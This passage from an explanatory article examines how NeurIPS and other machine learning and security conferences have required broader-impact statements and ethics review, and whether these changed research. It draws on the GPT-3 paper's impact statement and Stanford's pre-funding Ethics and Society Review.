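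A separate question in the 2026 template covers safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. NeurIPS suggests usage guidelines, restricted access or safety filters, and asks authors to make a good-faith effort. This is closer to a rule about withholding than anything in the 2020 statement, but it applies only to data and models. Authors whose main contribution is a new algorithm must explain how to reproduce it, so they have no obvious way to publish a dangerous method while withholding its details.

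The Code of Ethics, which NeurIPS (2026) includes in its handbook for the main track, is firmer. Authors should consider whether anyone could foreseeably use their technology to injure or kill people, including through misuse. NeurIPS does not accept research "whose primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems". Authors who expose a security flaw should follow the system owner's disclosure procedure, which usually means reporting the flaw privately before publishing it. NeurIPS can investigate violations even after publication and revoke a paper's published status.

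Ethics reviewers only advise the program committee, which makes all decisions, according to the May 2026 call for volunteers (NeurIPS, 2026). On rare occasions, the committee rejects papers for gross violations of the code. In past cases, authors received detailed guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit.

Technical reviewers can do more. A note on the 2026 review form gives a paper that "fails to discuss dual-use implications" as an example of a clear ethics concern. Reviewers should take such a case to the area chair without requesting an ethics review, and may ask for revisions or recommend rejection. They should also give the two highest scores only to papers with no unaddressed ethical considerations. As written, these rules are stricter than the 2020 rule on weak statements and closer to the 2018 proposal.

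It is also hard to reconcile with the assurance that authors may answer "no". And it depends on technical reviewers recognizing dual-use research, although they flagged papers very inconsistently in 2021. The conference has since more than doubled in size. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the main track received 21,575 submissions in 2025, and the organisers had to rely on more first-time area chairs. At the 2023 rate, reviewers would have flagged about 690 of those papers.

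### Other conferences

Conferences on natural language processing developed similar rules at about the same time, and the NeurIPS chairs borrowed from them in 2021. That year NAACL, the field's North American conference, let authors add an optional section on ethical considerations outside the page limit and gave technical reviewers a list of ethics questions to consider for each paper. The reviewers flagged 143 of 1,797 main-track submissions, or 8% (NAACL, 2021), nearly three times the NeurIPS rate.

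Reviewers for NAACL and two smaller tracks flagged 156 papers. The chairs of the ethics committee removed those flagged without good reason, which left 113 for the committee to read. Thirty of the flagged papers were still being considered for acceptance when the ethics chairs made their recommendations. The ethics chairs recommended accepting 11 as they were, accepting 15 conditionally and rejecting four on ethical grounds, but the chairs of each track made the final decisions.

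The chairs therefore wanted nearly two thirds of the papers still under consideration to be changed or rejected. The comparable share at NeurIPS 2021 was about a fifth. The difference may partly reflect the subject matter, since language researchers often use people's writing and hire workers to label it. Many of the concerns NAACL described were about workers' pay, scraped data and the treatment of identity. Authors can fix problems like these, or at least document them properly, more easily than they can prevent others from misusing a published method.

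The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs NAACL and several related conferences, later adopted the *Responsible NLP Research checklist* for its shared reviewing system, ACL Rolling Review. The checklist is based largely on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist. Authors also have to discuss potential positive or negative impacts in the paper itself, and ACL Rolling Review still leaves the optional ethics section out of the page count. Misleading answers on the checklist can lead to desk rejection. ACL Rolling Review restated this penalty in June 2025, when it announced that accepted papers would have to include their checklists, starting with that year's EMNLP conference.

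ICML adopted a requirement closer to the 2020 NeurIPS statement. For 2024, it required an impact statement in every paper, outside the page limit, and supplied a stock sentence for authors who saw no consequence that needed highlighting, much as NeurIPS had done in 2020.

ICLR, another large machine learning conference, has its own code of ethics and allows authors to add an ethics statement. Its code has influenced other organisers, including those of the European conference ECML PKDD, who credited it as the inspiration for the code they drafted in February 2026 (*Ethics*, 2026). Bengio and colleagues named CVPR, the main computer vision conference, among those that had taken steps to set ethical expectations by 2021.

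Computer security researchers face the problem of misuse more directly, because they routinely publish ways to attack systems. USENIX Security, one of their leading conferences, required authors to discuss the ethics of their work in every 2025 submission.

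## Was the requirement box-ticking or a working norm?

Other conferences copied the idea, which doesn't prove that it worked. Authors who treat a requirement as box-ticking comply without giving harm any real thought. If the requirement has become a working norm, authors keep considering harm when nobody makes them. The 2020 requirement does badly on this test. About 90% of that year's accepted papers had a statement that did more than opt out, but the share discussing impact fell to about a third once NeurIPS made the discussion voluntary. One year is a short time for a norm to form, though. NeurIPS also began counting the text toward the page limit, so even authors who cared about impact had a reason to cut it.

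### What supporters expected

Prunkl and colleagues made the fullest case for the requirement. They had a stake in it, since five of the six had helped to write one of the unofficial guides for authors. They still thought success was "by no means guaranteed" and wanted conferences to keep such a rule only if its benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

The hoped-for benefits were anticipation, action, reflection and coordination. Researchers know their own methods, so they could spot likely uses and technical weaknesses sooner than regulators, who usually lag behind. Early warnings would give other researchers time to develop safeguards and policymakers time to prevent harm. Authors who reflected on their work might choose better projects later. Readers of many statements could see which risks researchers agreed on and which they still needed to discuss.

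They also described six ways the requirement could backfire. Statements might be uninformative or misleading. Researchers might conclude that a paragraph is enough to deal with ethics, or come to resent the subject. Readers might feel falsely reassured. The rule might signal that ethics is something to add at the end, or that individual authors are the best judges of their own work. It might also divide the field along political or institutional lines. The British research funder UKRI had already dropped a separate impact section from its grant applications because it wanted applicants to build impact into the project.

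The 2020 statements offer little evidence that researchers got better at anticipating harms. The harms authors named most often, such as bias and loss of privacy, were already in the news, so the statements gave policymakers little warning. They helped somewhat more with coordination, since several groups of researchers read large numbers of them and reported which concerns recurred.

Supporters could fairly answer that habits take time to form. The Partnership on AI, in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), compared anticipating impacts to exercising a muscle that gradually grows stronger, and expected reviewers to become more consistent as norms emerged. NeurIPS ended the requirement too soon to test this. Its reviewers had longer to practise, but in 2022 they still flagged many papers with no apparent ethical issue. ICML has run a longer trial, requiring statements since 2024, but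 authors who use its stock sentence get no practice.

### Incentives

Authors had little to gain from a careful statement. Prunkl and colleagues pointed out that working on it close to a deadline took time away from the paper, and that companies have commercial and legal reasons to play down some risks. There was also little penalty for ignoring the rule. The program chairs, quoted on Andrew Gelman's blog, said they had not rejected any submission for leaving the section out, though they required it in the final version of accepted papers.

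A frank statement might even get the paper flagged. In the same 2020 post, Jessica Hullman concluded that an author who knew of a risk that reviewers were unlikely to notice would be "slightly safer" not mentioning it.

Hecht and his co-authors had accepted that some statements would be boilerplate and thought that better than silence. Other supporters tried to improve the incentives. Prunkl and colleagues suggested awarding prizes for good statements and encouraging authors to cite them. The Partnership on AI wanted reviewers to reward thoroughness, and warned conferences against judging a paper's danger only by the risks its authors disclosed.

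*A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (Hullman, 2024) proposed that authors discuss impact in the related-work section and cite experts who have studied the harms, instead of brainstorming on their own. Authors would have an incentive to do this well because they know that reviewers may penalize them for overlooking relevant earlier work. A commenter objected that authors would hurriedly copy the same few citations from one another, and that critics would rush to write the standard critical paper on each popular technique. The commenter argued that this would be worse than empty statements, which only waste time, because empty citations would reward bad scholarship. Nobody seems to have tried the proposal at a large conference, so the commenter's prediction remains a guess, but copied boilerplate had already appeared in the first year of the NeurIPS requirement.

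The critics are mostly right that authors had little incentive to write careful statements. Most of the authors surveyed spent less than two hours on theirs, and many published statements were perfunctory. Still, Nanayakkara and colleagues report that some authors wrote detailed case studies, including one group that considered how its method might affect parole decisions.

### Whether computer scientists can foresee harm

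Better incentives won't help authors who don't know enough to assess the broader impacts of their research. In *Cyborg Perspectives on Computing Research Reform*, Williams and Gilbert (2019) responded to the 2018 proposal by questioning whether most researchers know enough about history and activist movements to recognize harm to marginalized groups. Prunkl and colleagues similarly worried that, since nobody would ask an ethicist to write a statement on whether a definition of fairness is computationally feasible, asking computer scientists to assess effects on society might suggest that such work requires no expertise.

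Many effects also depend on how people respond to a technology. The Computing Community Consortium (2024), a US group that promotes computing research, gave the example of driverless cars, which will probably use less energy per mile but could still raise total emissions if people travel more as a result. An engineer who understood the car perfectly could still be wrong about whether it would raise or lower emissions. Boyarskaya and colleagues wrote that kinds of failure nobody has yet observed are hard to foresee, even if they look obvious afterwards.

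Hullman argued that if the consequences are subtle enough to require careful reflection, people who have never considered them are unlikely to describe them well. She was therefore unconvinced by the usual reply that authors understand their work better than anyone else and only have to address what they can foresee.

The evidence suggests that researchers are good at one part of the task, describing how their methods might fail. Nanayakkara and colleagues found that authors in 2020 did this carefully. Some wrote that their approximations could "fail without warning", and others that a worker's data-entry mistake could lead the algorithm to a wrong recommendation. Few outsiders would know enough about a new method to identify such problems.

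Researchers seem to be worse at working out who would be hurt. At Stanford University, a panel of academics from many disciplines reviews the risks of proposed AI projects. In its first year, the panel raised new ethical issues about 26 of 35 small projects, although the researchers had already written roughly a page on the risks (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021, *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*). The most common new issue was harm to particular groups in society, raised for 11 projects. This supports Williams and Gilbert's doubt, although the panel was asked to find problems and so was likely to find some.

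In the British trial with nanoscientists, most applicants felt "out of their depth", but those who examined wider impacts more fully had brought in specialists from other disciplines. NeurIPS authors could have done the same, but few seem to have sought outside help for a paragraph they expected reviewers to ignore.

### Unclear purpose and false reassurance

Hullman attended workshops at NeurIPS 2020 partly to find out what the organisers wanted. In her post on Andrew Gelman's blog, she identified four aims: to give researchers practice at reflecting on ethics, to make papers more balanced, to prompt research on reducing harm, and to learn how researchers react to such a request.

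A rule that serves one of these aims can serve another badly. Even a clumsy, unpublished statement gives authors practice, but statements that readers use to judge a technology must be accurate and checked by someone competent. Authors who didn't know which aim was intended could not tell how much work to do.

Advocates often called the requirement an experiment. That is a reasonable defence of starting without settled norms, but Hullman thought calling it that would make researchers less willing to trust the organisers. It was also a weak experiment, because it had no comparison group and no measure of success announced in advance.

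A poor statement could also do harm if people relied on it. The Partnership on AI feared that researchers and reviewers who believed they had covered every risk might be less alert to one they had missed, especially if they assessed the risks only once. Some authors in 2020 wrote that their work would have no negative consequences. But there is little sign that anybody was reassured, since most authors surveyed thought the statements had no influence even on reviewers. The danger would be greater if funders or companies accepted a published statement as evidence that somebody had assessed a technology. Language models can now write a fluent statement in seconds, so polished writing is weaker evidence of reflection than it was in 2020.

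### Changed papers and changed research

The best evidence that the requirement had an effect is still the contrast between the 2020 statements and the influential older papers that Birhane and colleagues studied, which almost never discussed harm. But this shows only that authors write about harm when a conference tells them to, which they could do without changing how they conduct their research.

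Hecht and colleagues hypothesized that their proposal would make researchers consider negative impacts more deeply. Confirming this would require knowing what authors did differently, such as choosing another project, collecting other data or withholding a tool. Srikumar, Finlay and colleagues (2022) noted in *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research* that authors may have written their statements at the end of their projects, which makes it hard to know whether writing them affected the direction of anyone's research.

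Researchers sometimes abandon a field because of its effects. Joseph Redmon, who developed the widely used object-recognition system YOLO, said during the debate over the new NeurIPS rule that he had stopped working on computer vision because of its military and surveillance uses. He made that decision before NeurIPS papers had to include an impact statement.

Ethics review led to the clearest changes at NeurIPS 2020. Some authors had to remove datasets before publication, but this affected only a handful of papers.

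A commenter on Hullman's post suggested exempting a random half of NeurIPS papers from the requirement and comparing the two groups' effects a year later. A single paper's effect on society would be almost impossible to measure. Organisers could more easily ask authors in both groups about their next projects, or check whether they had added safeguards to their code and data. Without such a trial, the statements' effect on research is unknown, but it was probably small because authors spent so little time on them.

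### The limits for dual-use research

Even a carefully written statement comes late for dual-use research, because by then the work is finished and often public as a preprint. If a conference rejects a paper that is already online, the authors lose a publication, but anyone who wants to misuse the method can still read about it. The Partnership on AI also noted that some AI research never goes through peer review.

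The requirement also relied on disclosure alone. Disclosure helps if somebody can act on the warning, for example by fixing a vulnerable program, but much less if the method has no simple countermeasure.

The Partnership on AI warned that describing misuse might also provide a "roadmap" for malicious actors. The concern is small for most of the 2020 statements, because criminals would learn nothing new from a sentence saying that they might make fake videos. It grows as statements improve, because the details a biologist would want when assessing a design tool, such as which dangerous molecules it makes easier to produce and what skills are still needed, would also be useful to somebody planning an attack.

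The Partnership suggested that authors could give reviewers the full discussion and redact parts of it before publication. That would require a confidential channel and reviewers qualified to judge the danger. The reviewers' comments would also need protection, because NeurIPS made some of its ethics reviews public in 2021.

### The GPT-3 paper

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 shows the difference between describing misuse and restricting it. OpenAI posted the paper as a preprint in late May 2020, more than six months before the conference. The paper's impact statement, the longest of that year, listed misuses such as disinformation, spam, phishing and fraudulent academic essays. It also covered which kinds of malicious actor might have the skill and motive to use language models, tests for gender, racial and religious bias, and the energy needed for training.

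The GPT-3 paper's impact statement was far more informative than the average one and gave other researchers specific problems to study, but it did not stop anybody from using GPT-3 to write spam. OpenAI prevented such misuse, as far as anyone did, by keeping the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) private. From June 2020, it let selected applicants use the model through its own servers, where it could set rules and cut off people who broke them.

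NeurIPS required none of these controls, and they would have worked just as well if OpenAI had written "not applicable" in its statement. Anybody with enough computing power could have run the model without supervision if OpenAI had published the weights, even with the same 4,337-word statement. The statement is also poor evidence that the requirement made OpenAI consider misuse, because the company had already released GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2, in stages in 2019 over similar concerns.

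Controlling access also had limits. The paper described the model's design and showed that making language models much larger gave them striking new abilities, which encouraged others to build their own. In 2022 Meta gave approved researchers access to a model of about the same size, and an international collaboration called BigScience released another that anyone could download. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to keep the weights private. The Partnership on AI observed that outsiders struggle to tell legitimate caution from protecting valuable technology.

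### Proposed remedies

The Partnership's white paper, published in May 2021, addressed several of these problems with six recommendations, two each for researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. Researchers should report more about their work, including its likely consequences and the computing power it used, and should make such discussions normal. Research leaders should review consequences early and commend people who find risks. Conferences and journals should have peer reviewers check how well authors have considered consequences, and should set up a separate review to decide whether a paper is too dangerous to publish in full.

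To discourage boilerplate, the Partnership on AI advised authors to focus on what their paper newly makes possible and to cite earlier work for the general risks of their field. The statement for a small advance could therefore be very short. The Partnership recognized that a small improvement can still push a harmful technology into widespread use, but left such cases to the separate review, where reviewers could ask authors to redact a method, release it in stages or give the code only to vetted people. These measures can work, but only if the authors haven't already posted everything.

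Biologists have struggled with this too. The Partnership described a case in which the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended redacting parts of some research, then reversed its decision after the researchers revised the manuscript. The board could only advise, so it is unclear whether anyone would have followed the original recommendation. Conference volunteers would have less expertise in national security and only a few weeks to decide.

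Srikumar and colleagues wanted conferences to study the effects of ethics review, try different versions of it, and have organisers meet regularly to compare results with each other and with people outside the field. They were less concerned with the design of any one rule. They suggested that conferences new to ethics review might make it voluntary at first, so that authors could learn without a reason to game it. The experience of NeurIPS suggests that most authors may not take part in a voluntary process. Better evidence about reviewing finished papers would also not make the reviews happen earlier.

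Stanford's Ethics and Society Review takes place before the research begins. Researchers who apply for certain grants must describe their project's risks to society and explain how they will reduce them. The funder first chooses proposals on scientific merit. At least two members of the review panel then read each chosen proposal and can ask for changes, and the researchers receive no money until the process is complete. The organisers added the section on reducing risks after early applicants named problems but argued that these were unlikely, much as NeurIPS authors had done.

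Bernstein and colleagues reported on the first 41 proposals, six large and 35 small. The panel asked for further responses on all six large projects and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported every project. In a survey about the small grants, 58% of respondents said the process had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. The survey was small, and Stanford CASBS, the university centre that administers the review, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for the 58% figure.

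Interviews with 16 researchers provide firmer evidence, because four of them named something they had changed. One had reworked the project's main question around privacy, and another had changed how the project handled privacy and dual use. Another said the panel's advice came too late because the data were already collected. Bernstein and colleagues cautioned that they had no measure of what researchers thought beforehand and that some had applied partly because of the review. Still, the studies of NeurIPS statements contain no such reports of changed research.

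Researchers raised dual-use concerns in ten of the 35 small proposals, and the panel raised new ones in eight. The review sometimes had little effect. One team admitted that authoritarian governments might use its satellite-image models for surveillance, but argued that such governments already had better data. The panel replied that merely naming misuse "does not carry teeth" and suggested further steps, but did not require an answer.

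By late 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, and deliberate misuse had come up as a risk in 61% of projects at Stanford's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2024). One team planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. While filling in the form, the researchers realized that somebody could use the algorithm to design poisons. They promised to publicize its intended uses and monitor how people used it, and the panel encouraged them to go further. They consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and asked the panel for more help. The panel then developed a framework for dealing with the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

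A NeurIPS reviewer would have seen that project only after the team had built the algorithm. But Stanford's method depends on a funder that can withhold money and on academics who have time to discuss each proposal. It could not have covered GPT-3, because OpenAI funded that work itself, and it would be very hard to extend to the more than 20,000 papers NeurIPS now receives each year.
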